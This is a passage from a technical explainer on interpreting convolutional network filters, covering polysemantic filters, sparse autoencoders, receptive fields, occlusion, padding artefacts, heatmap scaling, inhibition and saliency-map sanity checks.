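Suppose 5% of a filter's strong responses come from a second pattern. If a researcher independently draws nine strongly activating images, the chance that none of them shows the second pattern is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. The researcher would need 59 images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Top images are not independent draws, and choosing the strongest responses can make the problem worse. In the example, a wheel raises channel A to 4 and a leaf raises it to 3. If the dataset contains nine photographs of wheels, they fill all nine top places, however many photographs of leaves it also contains.

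Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, avoids this by dividing the range from 0 to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and picking random images from each. For channel A, each interval is 0.4 wide. The leaves fall into the interval from 2.8 to 3.2, which contains no full-strength wheels that could displace them from the sample.

Sampling from equal activation intervals works better than drawing random images from the dataset, because most positions in most images barely activate a filter. Equal intervals ensure that the sample includes both strong and middling responses, but it may still miss a rare pattern. If the second pattern accounts for 5% of every interval, a sample of five images from each of the ten intervals will miss it about 8% of the time. Images from the lower intervals are also harder to interpret, because a weak response can come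 from a faint version of the main pattern, interference or something else. Rescaling each heatmap separately makes this harder still by hiding how weak the response is.

Sampling can reveal that a filter is polysemantic, but it can't separate the patterns. That requires a different unit of analysis.

### Splitting filters with sparse autoencoders

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five earliest layers of Inception V1 that researchers had previously studied filter by filter. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers x that a layer outputs at one position and approximates it as a sum:

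x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, which the autoencoder learns once and uses for all images. Each f says how strongly that direction is present at this position and can't be negative. The constant b is the same everywhere. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of all f, each multiplied by the length of its d)

The second term pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at a time. In the example, the outputs for a leaf are (3, 3). With directions of length 1, the autoencoder could write them as 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), for a total activation of 6. If it has also learned the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), it can write them as 4.24 × (0.71, 0.71), for a total activation of 4.24. Both reproduce the leaf's outputs, but the second has the smaller penalty, so training favors learning a separate leaf direction, even without labels for leaves.

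Gorton gave the autoencoders between two and eight times as many directions as there were channels, to leave room for superposition. She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, with probability proportional to the size of their activations, because most positions show background and produce small activations. She trained each autoencoder until it had processed about five billion lists of activations. Inception V1 divides later layers into branches with different window sizes, and she used only one branch of each of the last two layers to save computation.

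The best-known filters in these layers are curve detectors. Several kinds of experiment have confirmed that each responds to curves of one orientation, but some orientations have no matching filter. Gorton measured how her learned directions responded to computer-drawn curves. Some directions closely matched the known filters, and others responded to the missing orientations. A researcher who inspected only single filters would have concluded that the layer could not represent these curves separately.

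Gorton also looked at how the autoencoder broke down filters that seemed polysemantic. It described one filter, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly with three directions, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third direction was a failure of the autoencoder. When she trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ, the maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell and the maximum activations of the single-curve directions rose.

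This fits her suspicion, but it also shows that the result depends on λ. A larger penalty favours descriptions with fewer active directions, whether or not the rest of the network treats the two curves separately. Settling that would require testing whether later layers use the two directions differently.

The autoencoder also split filter 44 of the second layer, which earlier researchers had been unable to categorise, into parts that included detectors for colour contrasts and for brightness gradients in various orientations. A filter in the last of the five layers had seemed to detect boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder divided it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. This second split is less clearly an improvement, because the original filter may simply have been a single boundary detector that responded more strongly to fur.

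Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without systematically measuring how typical they are. She had also expected most patterns to stay within one branch of a layer, but when she later trained autoencoders on all branches together, even the most concentrated direction had only about 80% of its weight in the branch she had studied. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main finding is less affected, but the original autoencoders must have missed patterns that are spread across branches.

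### What makes single channels special

Defenders of single filters can point to the ReLU, which acts on each channel separately. In a purely linear network, two channels A and B could be replaced with the rotated pair (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2, and the next layer could undo the rotation so that nothing changed. With a ReLU in between, the network would behave differently. If A is 3 and B is −3, the ReLU normally outputs 3 and 0. After the rotation, the values are 0 and −4.24, and the ReLU turns both into 0, so the response of the first filter is lost.

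The channels are thus not an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues call non-arbitrary axes a privileged basis and give the neurons of convolutional networks as an example. They expect a privileged basis to encourage patterns to line up with single neurons, while superposition makes this alignment less likely.

Zhou and colleagues compared single filters with random combinations of filters. They rotated the 256 activation maps from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, replacing them with 256 random combinations of the same maps. This rotation lost no information, and after the later layers were retrained, accuracy was 51.9% with the original maps and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They then used Network Dissection to count how many human-labelled concepts, such as "car" or "striped", matched at least one map. The rotated maps matched 80% fewer concepts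 than the originals. Partial rotations reduced the count less.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that random directions are as meaningful as single units. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a rotated map were highly consistent, but across the whole dataset the map overlapped less with the labelled heads than the best filter's map did. Szegedy and colleagues judged top images by eye, so they could not have seen this difference, which helps explain why random directions and single units had looked alike.

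The experiment doesn't show that most filters detect only one pattern, because the threshold for a match was low. Zhou and colleagues counted a match if the overlap between a filter's map and a concept exceeded 4% of the total area the two covered. If a filter and a concept each mark 100 places, an overlap of 8 is enough, since 8/192 is about 4.2%. The filter's other 92 places could contain anything. Each filter also received only its best label. The paper pictures one filter that fires on both horses and dogs, and another that fires on white ellipsoids and jets.

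If filters share patterns because there are too few of them, as superposition suggests, adding filters should reduce the sharing. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the last layer to 768 filters, the layer matched many more distinct concepts, with about the same classification accuracy. Increasing it to 1,024 or 2,048 filters added few more. They also found that adding batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, to AlexNet considerably reduced the number of matched concepts, perhaps because it makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Batch normalisation is standard in ResNets, so filters in newer networks could be less special than those in AlexNet, although a 152-layer ResNet matched more concepts than any other network they compared.

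Many networks contain some filters that each respond to a single pattern. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable units in networks trained with and without labels. But a researcher can't conclude from this that any particular filter responds to only one pattern.

### Comparing filters with learned directions

Rotating a layer at random compares filters with directions that nobody expects to be meaningful, so a fairer test uses directions chosen to fit the data. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) paired each of 80 units in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG16 with such a direction. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly, decomposed the whole layer's activations for those images into ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.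 They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which is simpler than a sparse autoencoder but also builds activations from non-negative parts.

In three experiments, 392 people chose which of two new photographs belonged with nine strongly activating ones:

| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, with similar contrasting images | 76.2% | 85.1% |
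| VGG16, with similar contrasting images | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the second and third experiments, the weakly activating examples came from the same or related ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones. This made it harder to succeed by elimination, though the researchers think they only partly solved the problem. The advantage of learned directions was larger in deeper layers.

People scored 4 to 9 points higher with learned directions than with single units, but they did well above chance with single units too. The experiment can't detect patterns that don't appear in the top images. A direction with consistent top images might respond to something else at lower activations, just as a filter might.

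The choice of unit also changed which network seemed easier to interpret. People did about equally well with single units from ResNet-50 and VGG16, but clearly better with ResNet-50's learned directions than with VGG16's. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet-50's directions were spread over more channels, which may explain why its single units gave it no advantage. Earlier comparisons based on single units, such as Zimmermann and colleagues' study of nine networks, may therefore partly reflect how well each network's patterns align with individual channels.

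Learned directions also seem easier to interpret than single neurons in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three transformers. The researchers and 16 non-experts rated pictures of learned directions and single neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the directions more interpretable in every layer. The directions also explained one network's behaviour better. Keeping only the most important ones recovered, on average, 94.1% of its preference for the correct class, compared with 61.4% for single neurons.

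These results are weaker evidence about convolutional filters than the size of the difference suggests. Kim and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. No ReLU acts on its channels separately, and Elhage and colleagues list it as an example of a representation without a privileged basis. Its single channels are therefore an easier baseline to beat than the filters of a convolutional layer.

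Directions may not be the right unit to interpret either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that making a direction stronger can switch later neurons on or off, so its effect can change with its strength. In the wheels and leaves example, a wheel twice as strong as before gives the outputs 8 and 0. The direction is unchanged, but A + B − 4 is now 4, so the leaf filter fires on a wheel.

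### Reading a learned direction

A sparse autoencoder doesn't label the directions it learns, so a person still has to find out what each one detects. At every position, the autoencoder multiplies the layer's outputs by the same weights, adds a constant and, in many versions, applies a ReLU. Each direction therefore has an activation map, just as a filter with a 1×1 window does. A researcher can turn this map into a heatmap or amplify the direction in a photograph, but can misread the results in the same ways as with a single filter.

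Kim and colleagues labelled about 6,600 directions by looking at the top-activating images for each, shown with the most strongly activating patch and its class. One direction in the first layer detects L-shaped corners that fit within a single image patch, but doesn't respond when the same corner falls across several patches. Pictures of corners would make it look like a more general detector than it is.

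In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft. The autoencoder represented the last stage's 768 channels with 8,192 directions and accounted for 99.8% of the variance in their activations, but not every direction was easy to name. Sharma chose eight for closer study partly because they looked interpretable, and several of these still responded to more than one thing. One fired mostly on the fairings under the wings but also on various parts of the fuselage.

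The network's maps have only 7×7 cells, so each heatmap is as coarse as those from the ResNet-50. Context also makes directions hard to interpret. The 50 patches that most strongly activated another direction showed mainly rear landing gear, with some engines, but all came from Boeing 737s, so they can't show whether the direction detects landing gear in general or something specific to that aircraft.

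## Does the bright region contain what made the filter fire?

The argument from elimination fails if the filter fired because of something outside the red region of the heatmap. A heatmap can mislead because each cell depends on more of the photograph than the patch it covers, and because enlargement, padding and rescaling change what the reader sees. It also doesn't show what lowered the filter's response.

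### Pixels outside the patch

In a heatmap from the last block of a ResNet-50, each cell covers a 32×32-pixel patch of a 224-pixel photograph. But the cell's receptive field is 483 pixels wide, according to *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, which gives it about 228 times the patch's area. The table uses the rule from the opening section to show how the receptive field reaches this width. It omits 1×1 convolutions, which add nothing to the width. A stage is a group of blocks that work at the same resolution.

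| Part of the network | Spacing (pixels) | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 convolution | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 3×3 max pooling | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Stage 1, three 3×3 convolutions | 4 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 35 |
| Stage 2, four 3×3 convolutions | 8 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 99 |
| Stage 3, six 3×3 convolutions | 16 | 6 × 32 = 192 | 291 |
| Stage 4, three 3×3 convolutions | 32 | 3 × 64 = 192 | 483 |

Some versions of the network reduce the resolution slightly later, in the first 3×3 convolution of a stage, and have a receptive field of 427 pixels. Deeper networks have much larger receptive fields. The *receptive field* software library, which accompanies the paper by Araujo, Norris and Sim, lists 1,027 pixels for ResNet-101 and 1,507 for ResNet-152.

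So if the red patch lies on a duck, the filter could in principle have fired because of water at the opposite edge of the picture. How plausible that is depends on the effective receptive field, the part of the receptive field that affects the cell appreciably. Luo and colleagues worked out its shape by following how influence spreads through a stack of convolutions. In a single row of pixels, with windows three pixels wide and all weights equal to 1, the number of paths from each pixel to the output cell is:

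```
1 layer          1  1  1
2 layers      1  2  3  2  1
3 layers   1  3  6  7  6  3  1
```

After three layers, the middle pixel has seven paths to the cell and each outermost pixel has one. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical path counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 times as much influence as a corner pixel.

With more layers, the numbers approach a Gaussian curve. Its standard deviation for n layers with windows of width k is

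√(n × (k² − 1)/12)

Five layers with 3×3 windows have a receptive field 11 pixels wide, and the influence of the pixels within it has a standard deviation of 1.8 pixels. With twenty layers, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide and the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels. Quadrupling the depth makes the receptive field almost four times as wide but only doubles the width of the region that most influences the filter's activation.

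This derivation assumes equal weights and no ReLU. Luo and colleagues also found roughly Gaussian profiles with random weights and ReLUs. They report that subsampling widens the effective receptive field, while skip connections, such as those in a ResNet, narrow it. Training also widens the field. In a ResNet for labelling street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective one grew from about 100 pixels in diameter before training to almost 150 afterwards.

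Even 150 pixels is a lot in a small photograph. If the last block of a ResNet-50 had a similar effective receptive field, each cell would depend appreciably on a region more than four patches wide. A red patch on the duck's head could then come from a filter that responds to the whole duck, or to the boundary between duck and water.

### Covering parts of the photograph

A researcher can find out which pixels a response depends on by covering part of the photograph and running it through the network again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the sum of one filter's activation map and the probability of the correct class. Plotting either value against the position of the square gives an occlusion map, which is lowest where the covered pixels matter most.

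The three published examples each use the filter in the top convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the photograph. In the first, covering a Pomeranian's face with a square reduced both the filter's response and the probability of "pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not a ball in the same picture, the network classified the picture as "tennis ball". In the second, the filter depended on text on a car, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In the third, the filter responded to faces, while the classifier depended on a dog. An occlusion map of the class score would thus have misidentified what the filter responded to in two of the three photographs.

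Zeiler and Fergus added up the whole activation map, so their occlusion maps show what the filter's total response depends on. To explain one bright cell, a researcher has to record only that cell's activation.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used occlusion to measure the receptive fields of single units. They studied two AlexNet networks, one trained to recognise scenes and the other on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the images with the highest activations and made about 5,000 copies of each, using random pixel values to cover a different 11×11-pixel square in every copy. Each square was offset three pixels from the next. They mapped the change in activation at each position, shifted the maps to centre the most active cell, and averaged them.

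| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the first of these layers, the measured receptive field nearly equals the theoretical one. In the last layer, it is little more than a third as wide and covers about an eighth of the area. This agrees with the theory of Luo and colleagues, although their measurement uses gradients and this one covers up parts of real images. Neighbouring pool5 cells are 32 pixels apart, so even the measured receptive field is more than twice as wide as the patch a cell would cover in a heatmap.

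The averages hide large differences between units, with a reported spread of about 20 pixels either way in pool5. Averaging over images can also hide how a unit behaves in a particular image, especially if it depends on a small detail in one and a large area in another.

Zhou and colleagues then used the measured receptive fields to cut out the active regions of images and showed crowd workers the 60 strongest regions for each unit. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit. For around 60% of the units in each layer, at least three quarters of the images fitted the theme. However, a common theme doesn't prove that the theme caused the response. For example, 60 cut-outs of ducks could all include some water, and the unit might be responding to the water.

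### When covering misleads

An occluding square can add a pattern as well as remove one. On a plain grey wall with pixel values of 0.5, the edge filter from the first example in the opening section outputs 0. If a black square covers part of the wall, its right-hand border creates an edge with a dark left column and a grey right column, and the filter outputs 1.5 there.

In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) found that the colour of the square affects which parts of an image appear important. They explain that this is why Zhou and colleagues filled their squares with random pixels, which are less likely to form a new feature by accident. A researcher can also repeat the test with several fillings and trust only the regions that matter in all of them.

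Covering one place at a time can miss a pattern that appears twice. Suppose a filter's response is the larger of two numbers, one for each eye of a dog, and both are 5. Covering either eye leaves the response at 5, so the occlusion map marks neither as important. Covering both reduces it to 0. A larger square may cover both eyes, but it also hides more of the face, so a drop in the response is harder to attribute to the eyes.

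The covered-patch experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues showed that people are poor at predicting these results from pictures. There is little reason to guess, because a computer can measure the effect directly.

### Smooth outlines and shifted patches

Enlarging a map creates outlines that don't correspond to anything the network computed. Suppose three neighbouring cells have the values 0, 1 and 0, and their centres are 32 pixels apart. Linear interpolation produces a peak with values above 0.5 everywhere within 16 pixels of its centre. The peak is equally wide whether the filter responded to a wire two pixels wide or to a bird that fills the patch. In two dimensions, the peak becomes a rounded blob, which a reader may see as the outline of a head.

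Drawing the 49 cells as plain squares avoids this. The picture looks cruder, but the reader can see that the map doesn't distinguish between places within a cell. A map from an earlier layer has more cells, but it shows the activations of a different filter, so it can't sharpen this filter's heatmap.

The blob may also be slightly out of place. In the ResNet-50 described by Araujo and colleagues, the receptive field of the first cell in a row runs from 239 pixels left of the photograph to pixel 243, so its centre is at pixel 2. Ordinary enlargement treats the same cell as a patch from pixel 0 to pixel 31, centred between pixels 15 and 16. Every other cell has the same offset, because both the patches and the receptive fields move in steps of 32 pixels. The heatmap is therefore about 13 pixels too far to the right and, if the padding is the same vertically, too far down. The learned weights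 may move the centre of influence again, so correcting the offset doesn't guarantee an exact position. The offset is too small to matter for a large animal but could move the peak from a bird's beak to its neck.

### Responses to the edge of the picture

Most convolutional layers add a border of zeros, called zero padding, around their input so that the output map doesn't shrink. A filter can respond to this border as if it were part of the picture. On the plain grey wall, the edge filter should output 0 everywhere. But at the left border, its left column covers zeros and its right column covers grey wall, so it outputs 1.5. At the right border it outputs −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The heatmap therefore shows a bright strip on the left, even though the picture contains no edge.

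In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) came across such effects in a traffic light detector. The detector found a small but clearly visible light in one frame of a road scene and missed it in the next, after the picture had moved slightly up or down. When they averaged the maps of single filters over many scenes, they saw lines that matched nothing in them.

To isolate the effect, the researchers ran an image consisting only of zeros through the network. The first layer's average map was constant, as expected, but its bias terms made the constant nonzero. The zeros added by the next layer therefore differed from the values around them, which gave that layer's map a one-pixel border of different values. The border grew thicker in later layers and by the eighth had begun to spread inwards. In one band of the image, these artefacts reduced the score for traffic lights.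 The detector gave a visible light in this band a score of 7%, but a high score when the researchers shifted the picture up or down.

The effect isn't always the same on all sides. Suppose a row of eight cells has one zero added at each end, making ten, and a window of width 3 moves along it with stride 2. The window starts at cells 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it covers the zero in cell 1 but never reaches the one in cell 10. If the row had nine cells before padding, the window would cover both zeros. Alsallakh and colleagues show that 224-pixel photographs cause this imbalance at every downsampling layer of a ResNet. Training with 225-pixel images removed the imbalance and made the average filters more symmetrical. It also raised accuracy in all five networks tested, by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

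Some filters seem to have learned to detect the border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) compared each filter's outputs along the four borders with its outputs in the rest of the map. An ordinary edge detector would also stand out in this comparison, because every border position contains an artificial edge and most central positions contain no edge. The paper therefore also compared the border values with the most extreme central values, and counted a filter as padding-aware only if its border values were distinctive in both comparisons.

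By this test, 81 filters in a ResNet were padding-aware, or 2.0% of those examined, compared with 2.7% in MobileNet and 1.7% in GoogLeNet. These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 increased the ResNet count from 81 to 193. In the examples that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues show, the distinctive border response disappeared when they replaced the padding zeros with a reflection of the neighbouring cells.

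One filter responded along the second row from the top, where its 3×3 window doesn't touch the padding. It evidently received information about the border from an earlier layer. Ignoring the outermost cells of a heatmap is therefore not enough to exclude such responses. It would also discard nearly half of a 7×7 map, since 24 of the 49 cells lie on the border.

A better check is to shift the photograph. If the bright region moves with the object, the object or something near it probably causes the response. If the region stays at the border, padding is the more likely explanation. Running a blank image through the network, as Alsallakh and colleagues did, also shows where a filter responds when the image has no content, although padding effects can change with the picture.

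Padding with mirrored values instead of zeros reduces the artefacts. The traffic light detector's average precision rose from 49.6% to 57% after retraining with mirror padding. This measure combines missed lights and false alarms, and was calculated at a standard threshold for how closely the predicted box must fit the light. But retraining produces a new network, whose filters may differ from those of the original.

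### Weak responses that look strong

A heatmap's bright region can be in the right place and still exaggerate the filter's response. Suppose a filter's strongest response is 12 in one photograph and 0.3 in another, and its lowest is 0 in both. Rescaling each map separately turns both maxima into 1, so both photographs get a deep red spot. Dividing both maps by the shared maximum of 12 gives maxima of 1 and 0.025, so the second photograph stays blue.

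Rescaling each heatmap separately can also make a strong response look weak. *Feature Accentuation* gives the example of a photograph full of bananas. If a banana filter responds with values between 10 and 12 everywhere, rescaling turns the 10 into 0, and some of the bananas end up deep blue. The filter's response to a photograph without bananas may vary only slightly, but rescaling stretches that variation over the same range of colours. The two heatmaps can then look alike even though the filter responded strongly to one photograph and hardly at all to the other.

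The paper's opacity mask avoids both problems because it takes its limits from many photographs, so all or none of a picture can be bright. With limits of 1 and 12, for example, a value of 0.3 becomes 0, 10 becomes 0.82 and 12 becomes 1.

If one unusual photograph in the collection produces a response of 120, dividing every response by the maximum turns 12 into 0.1 and makes nearly every other heatmap blue. Setting the upper limit of the colour scale at a high percentile, such as the value that only 1% of responses exceed, prevents this. Printing the strongest response next to each heatmap also helps, because readers can then tell 12 from 0.3 whatever the colours are.

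Rescaling each heatmap separately does the least harm with top images, because the filter responds strongly to all of them. It is more misleading when a researcher chooses a photograph for another reason, such as the network having misclassified it. The filter may have barely responded to that photograph, but the heatmap will still contain a red region that seems to need an explanation.

### What holds a response down

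Even a correctly scaled heatmap shows only where the response was positive. Suppose a banana filter adds evidence for a curved yellow shape and subtracts evidence for an eye. A banana gives 5 − 0 = 5. A duck's bill below an eye gives 5 − 5 = 0, and a blank wall gives 0 − 0 = 0. The heatmap is empty for both the duck and the wall, although the filter would have fired on the duck without the eye.

Borowski and colleagues contrasted the top images with the photographs that had the most negative responses before the ReLU. Those photographs don't solve this problem, because the negative values never reach the rest of the network. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that negative weights matter when they stop a filter from firing on something that would otherwise excite it.

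They also tested whether people can see how the two kinds of photograph are related. Forty-eight participants saw six images that strongly activate a direction in Inception V1. From nine new images, they chose another that activates it strongly and the one with the most negative response. Participants recognised the strongly activating image well in early, middle and late layers. They were significantly better at finding the negative image in the first convolutional layer than in the two later layers, perhaps because negative images in early layers often show the same pattern with its colours reversed.

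Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a filter at the same time. To find them, they multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the filter's response with respect to that activation:

contribution of activation i = hᵢ × ∂f/∂hᵢ

The positive contributions add up to E⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones to E⁻. In the banana example, the gradients are just the weights, +1 and −1:

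| Image | E⁺ | E⁻ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Duck's bill and eye | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This distinguishes the duck from the wall. Adding up the contributions at each position also gives a map. Hamblin and colleagues colour it red where the contributions are positive, blue where they are negative, and green where positive and negative contributions are both large. They use the same scale for all images, so the map of a blank wall stays empty.

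A well-known curve detector in Inception V1 has two kinds of tense image. In one, a curve that excites the filter and another that inhibits it lie in different places, and the map separates them into red and blue. In the other, different channels excite and inhibit the filter at the same position. The map is green there, so a reader can tell that something is suppressing the filter but can't identify it.

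The method depends on E⁺ − E⁻ being close to the actual response. Hamblin and colleagues tested this for class scores in several networks, and the match was good through most layers. It was much poorer for pixel contributions, and batch normalisation also weakened it. ResNets use batch normalisation, so the method may be less reliable for filters in a ResNet-50.

Superposition causes a further problem. In the earlier example with wheels, eyes and leaves, the wheel filter computes A − B, and a leaf produces the outputs 3 and 3, which gives the filter an E⁺ of 3 and an E⁻ of 3. This looks like suppression of something similar to a wheel, but the negative weight only cancels interference from an unrelated pattern. Hamblin and colleagues found signs of this in the deeper layers of Inception V1, where some photographs were among the 100 tensest for at least 15 of 20 sampled units. These photographs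 appeared to show a single clear subject, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle, so they are unlikely to have contained something relevant to each unit.

### Attributing the response to pixels

To show which pixels made a filter fire, a researcher can compute an attribution map with the filter's own activation as the output. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, developed a version of occlusion for this purpose. Instead of covering a patch with grey, they replace it with several plausible alternatives and average the results:

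evidence from patch w = f(x) − average of f(x with w replaced)

If the filter's response is 8 and replacing a patch three times gives responses of 3, 5 and 4, the average is 4, so the patch contributes 8 − 4 = 4. If the average were 10, the patch would contribute −2, meaning it had lowered the response. The map colours pixels with positive contributions red and those with negative contributions blue, so it can show suppression that an activation heatmap leaves out.

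A statistical model generates the replacement for each patch of 10×10 pixels from the remaining pixels of the 14×14 square around it. For example, it might fill a hole in a blue sky with more blue. The patches overlap, and each pixel's evidence is the average over all the patches that contain it.

This avoids the sharp borders of a grey square, but it gives little weight to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. If a filter responds to uniform blue sky, replacing a piece of sky with similar sky barely changes the response, so the map would wrongly show the sky as unimportant. The model is also only a multivariate Gaussian, so its replacements aren't always realistic.

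To describe a whole filter, Zintgraf and colleagues computed a map for each cell of its activation map and averaged the results. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, one filter responded to the eyes of animals and another mostly to the background. Their evidence is a few such pictures. Averaging can also cancel effects, because the same pixels may raise one cell's activation and lower another's. To check a particular red patch in a heatmap, it is better to compute the map for the corresponding cell alone.

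Analysing one image took half an hour for AlexNet, one hour for GoogLeNet and five hours for VGG on the hardware of the time. A 10×10 patch fits in 46,225 positions on a 224×224 image, and with 20 replacements for each position, the network must process more than 900,000 images.

Gradient methods need only one backward pass through the network, but they differ in what they do at a ReLU. Grün and colleagues compare three of them. Plain backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's original input was negative. The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus blocks it wherever the signal coming back is negative. Guided Backpropagation blocks it in both cases. Suppose three units had inputs of 3, −2 and 4, and the signals coming back to them are 1, 5 and −2:

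| Method | Signals passed on |
|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | 1, 0, −2 |
| Deconvolutional network | 1, 5, 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1, 0, 0 |

Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures in the comparison by Grün and colleagues. But it discards the −2, so it loses information about what reduced the response. A sharp picture may also reflect the edges in the photograph more than the chosen output.

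In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that produces the class scores and working back towards the image. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when its weights are randomized. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the later layers were randomized, but those from Guided Backpropagation barely did. Someone who judged the maps by how well they outlined the object would have preferred a method whose maps depended little on what those layers had learned.

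Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) extended this result in *When Explanations Lie*, finding that most of the modified backpropagation methods they examined ignore the weights of later layers. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticised the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Randomising from the top leaves the activations of the lower layers in place, and channels with large activations probably still contribute strongly to the output, so even a good map may change only partly. They also showed that uninformative maps can do well in the test. A map that doesn't change is suspect, but the amount of change can't be used to rank methods.

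For a single filter, the test should randomize the weights of the filter and the layers before it. Randomizing later layers doesn't change an activation heatmap, because the filter's output doesn't depend on them. A simpler check is to compute attribution maps for several filters in the same layer on the same photograph. If filters with very different top images all produce the same outline of a duck, the outline probably comes from the photograph or the method, and is weak evidence about any one filter.

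## Does the amplified pattern match what the filter uses in photographs?

Even if the bright region contains what activated a filter, amplification may add a different pattern there. Many combinations of channels in earlier layers can produce the same response in the filter. Gradient ascent follows whichever combination raises the response fastest, even one that photographs rarely produce.

Suppose a filter computes P + 3Q, where channel P responds to feathers and channel Q to a fine checked texture. Photographs of birds raise P to about 4, but no photograph raises Q above 0.2, so Q never contributes more than 0.6. If the search can change both channels equally easily, it will mostly increase Q, because Q has three times the weight. Raising Q from 0 to 5 takes the response from 4 to 19 and gives the bird a checked texture. A viewer would conclude that the filter detects this texture, although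 in photographs it fires because of feathers.

Two groups of researchers have looked for such detours by comparing the activations that different images produce in each layer. One found that synthetic visualisations take a different path through the network from photographs, and the other replied that amplified photographs take the same path as unamplified ones.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

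In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied Inception V1. They reasoned that if a synthetic visualisation of the class "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should also produce activations in the earlier layers similar to those produced by photographs of cats. They examined units in the last layer because each gives the score for one class, so it is clear what it should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each with Olah and colleagues' method, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

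To compare two images in a layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the activations have the same order from highest to lowest and −1 if the order is reversed. A layer with only four activations might give:

| Image | Activations | Correlation with the first cat |
|---|---|---|
| First photograph of a cat | 9, 5, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Second photograph of a cat | 6, 7, 3, 1 | 0.8 |
| Photograph of an aeroplane | 2, 1, 6, 4 | −0.6 |
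| Synthetic visualisation of "cat" | 3, 1, 9, 2 | 0 |

They then rescaled the results so that layers could be compared:

normalised similarity = (v − d)/(s − d)

Here v is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s the average between photographs of the same class, and d the average between photographs of different classes. In the example, this gives 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. A value of 0 means a visualisation of a cat resembles photographs of cats no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

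The normalised similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the low values extended to middle layers that respond to parts of objects. The later rise is weak evidence for the visualisations. The search maximises the class score, so the layers just before that score are likely to agree with photographs to some extent, and similar activations can arise in different ways.

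The values for early layers should be read with some caution. The comparison includes the position of each activation, so two photographs of cats can score as very different if one cat is on the left and the other on the right. If s is 0.12 and d is 0.10, an error of only 0.01 in v changes the normalised similarity by 0.5. The researchers left out the few layers in which s and d differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

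They also checked whether unfamiliar images in general would give similarly poor results, using two other collections of photographs, one with new pictures of the ImageNet classes and one with objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object in these collections still resembled each other much more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, although synthetic images may be far more unusual than any photograph.

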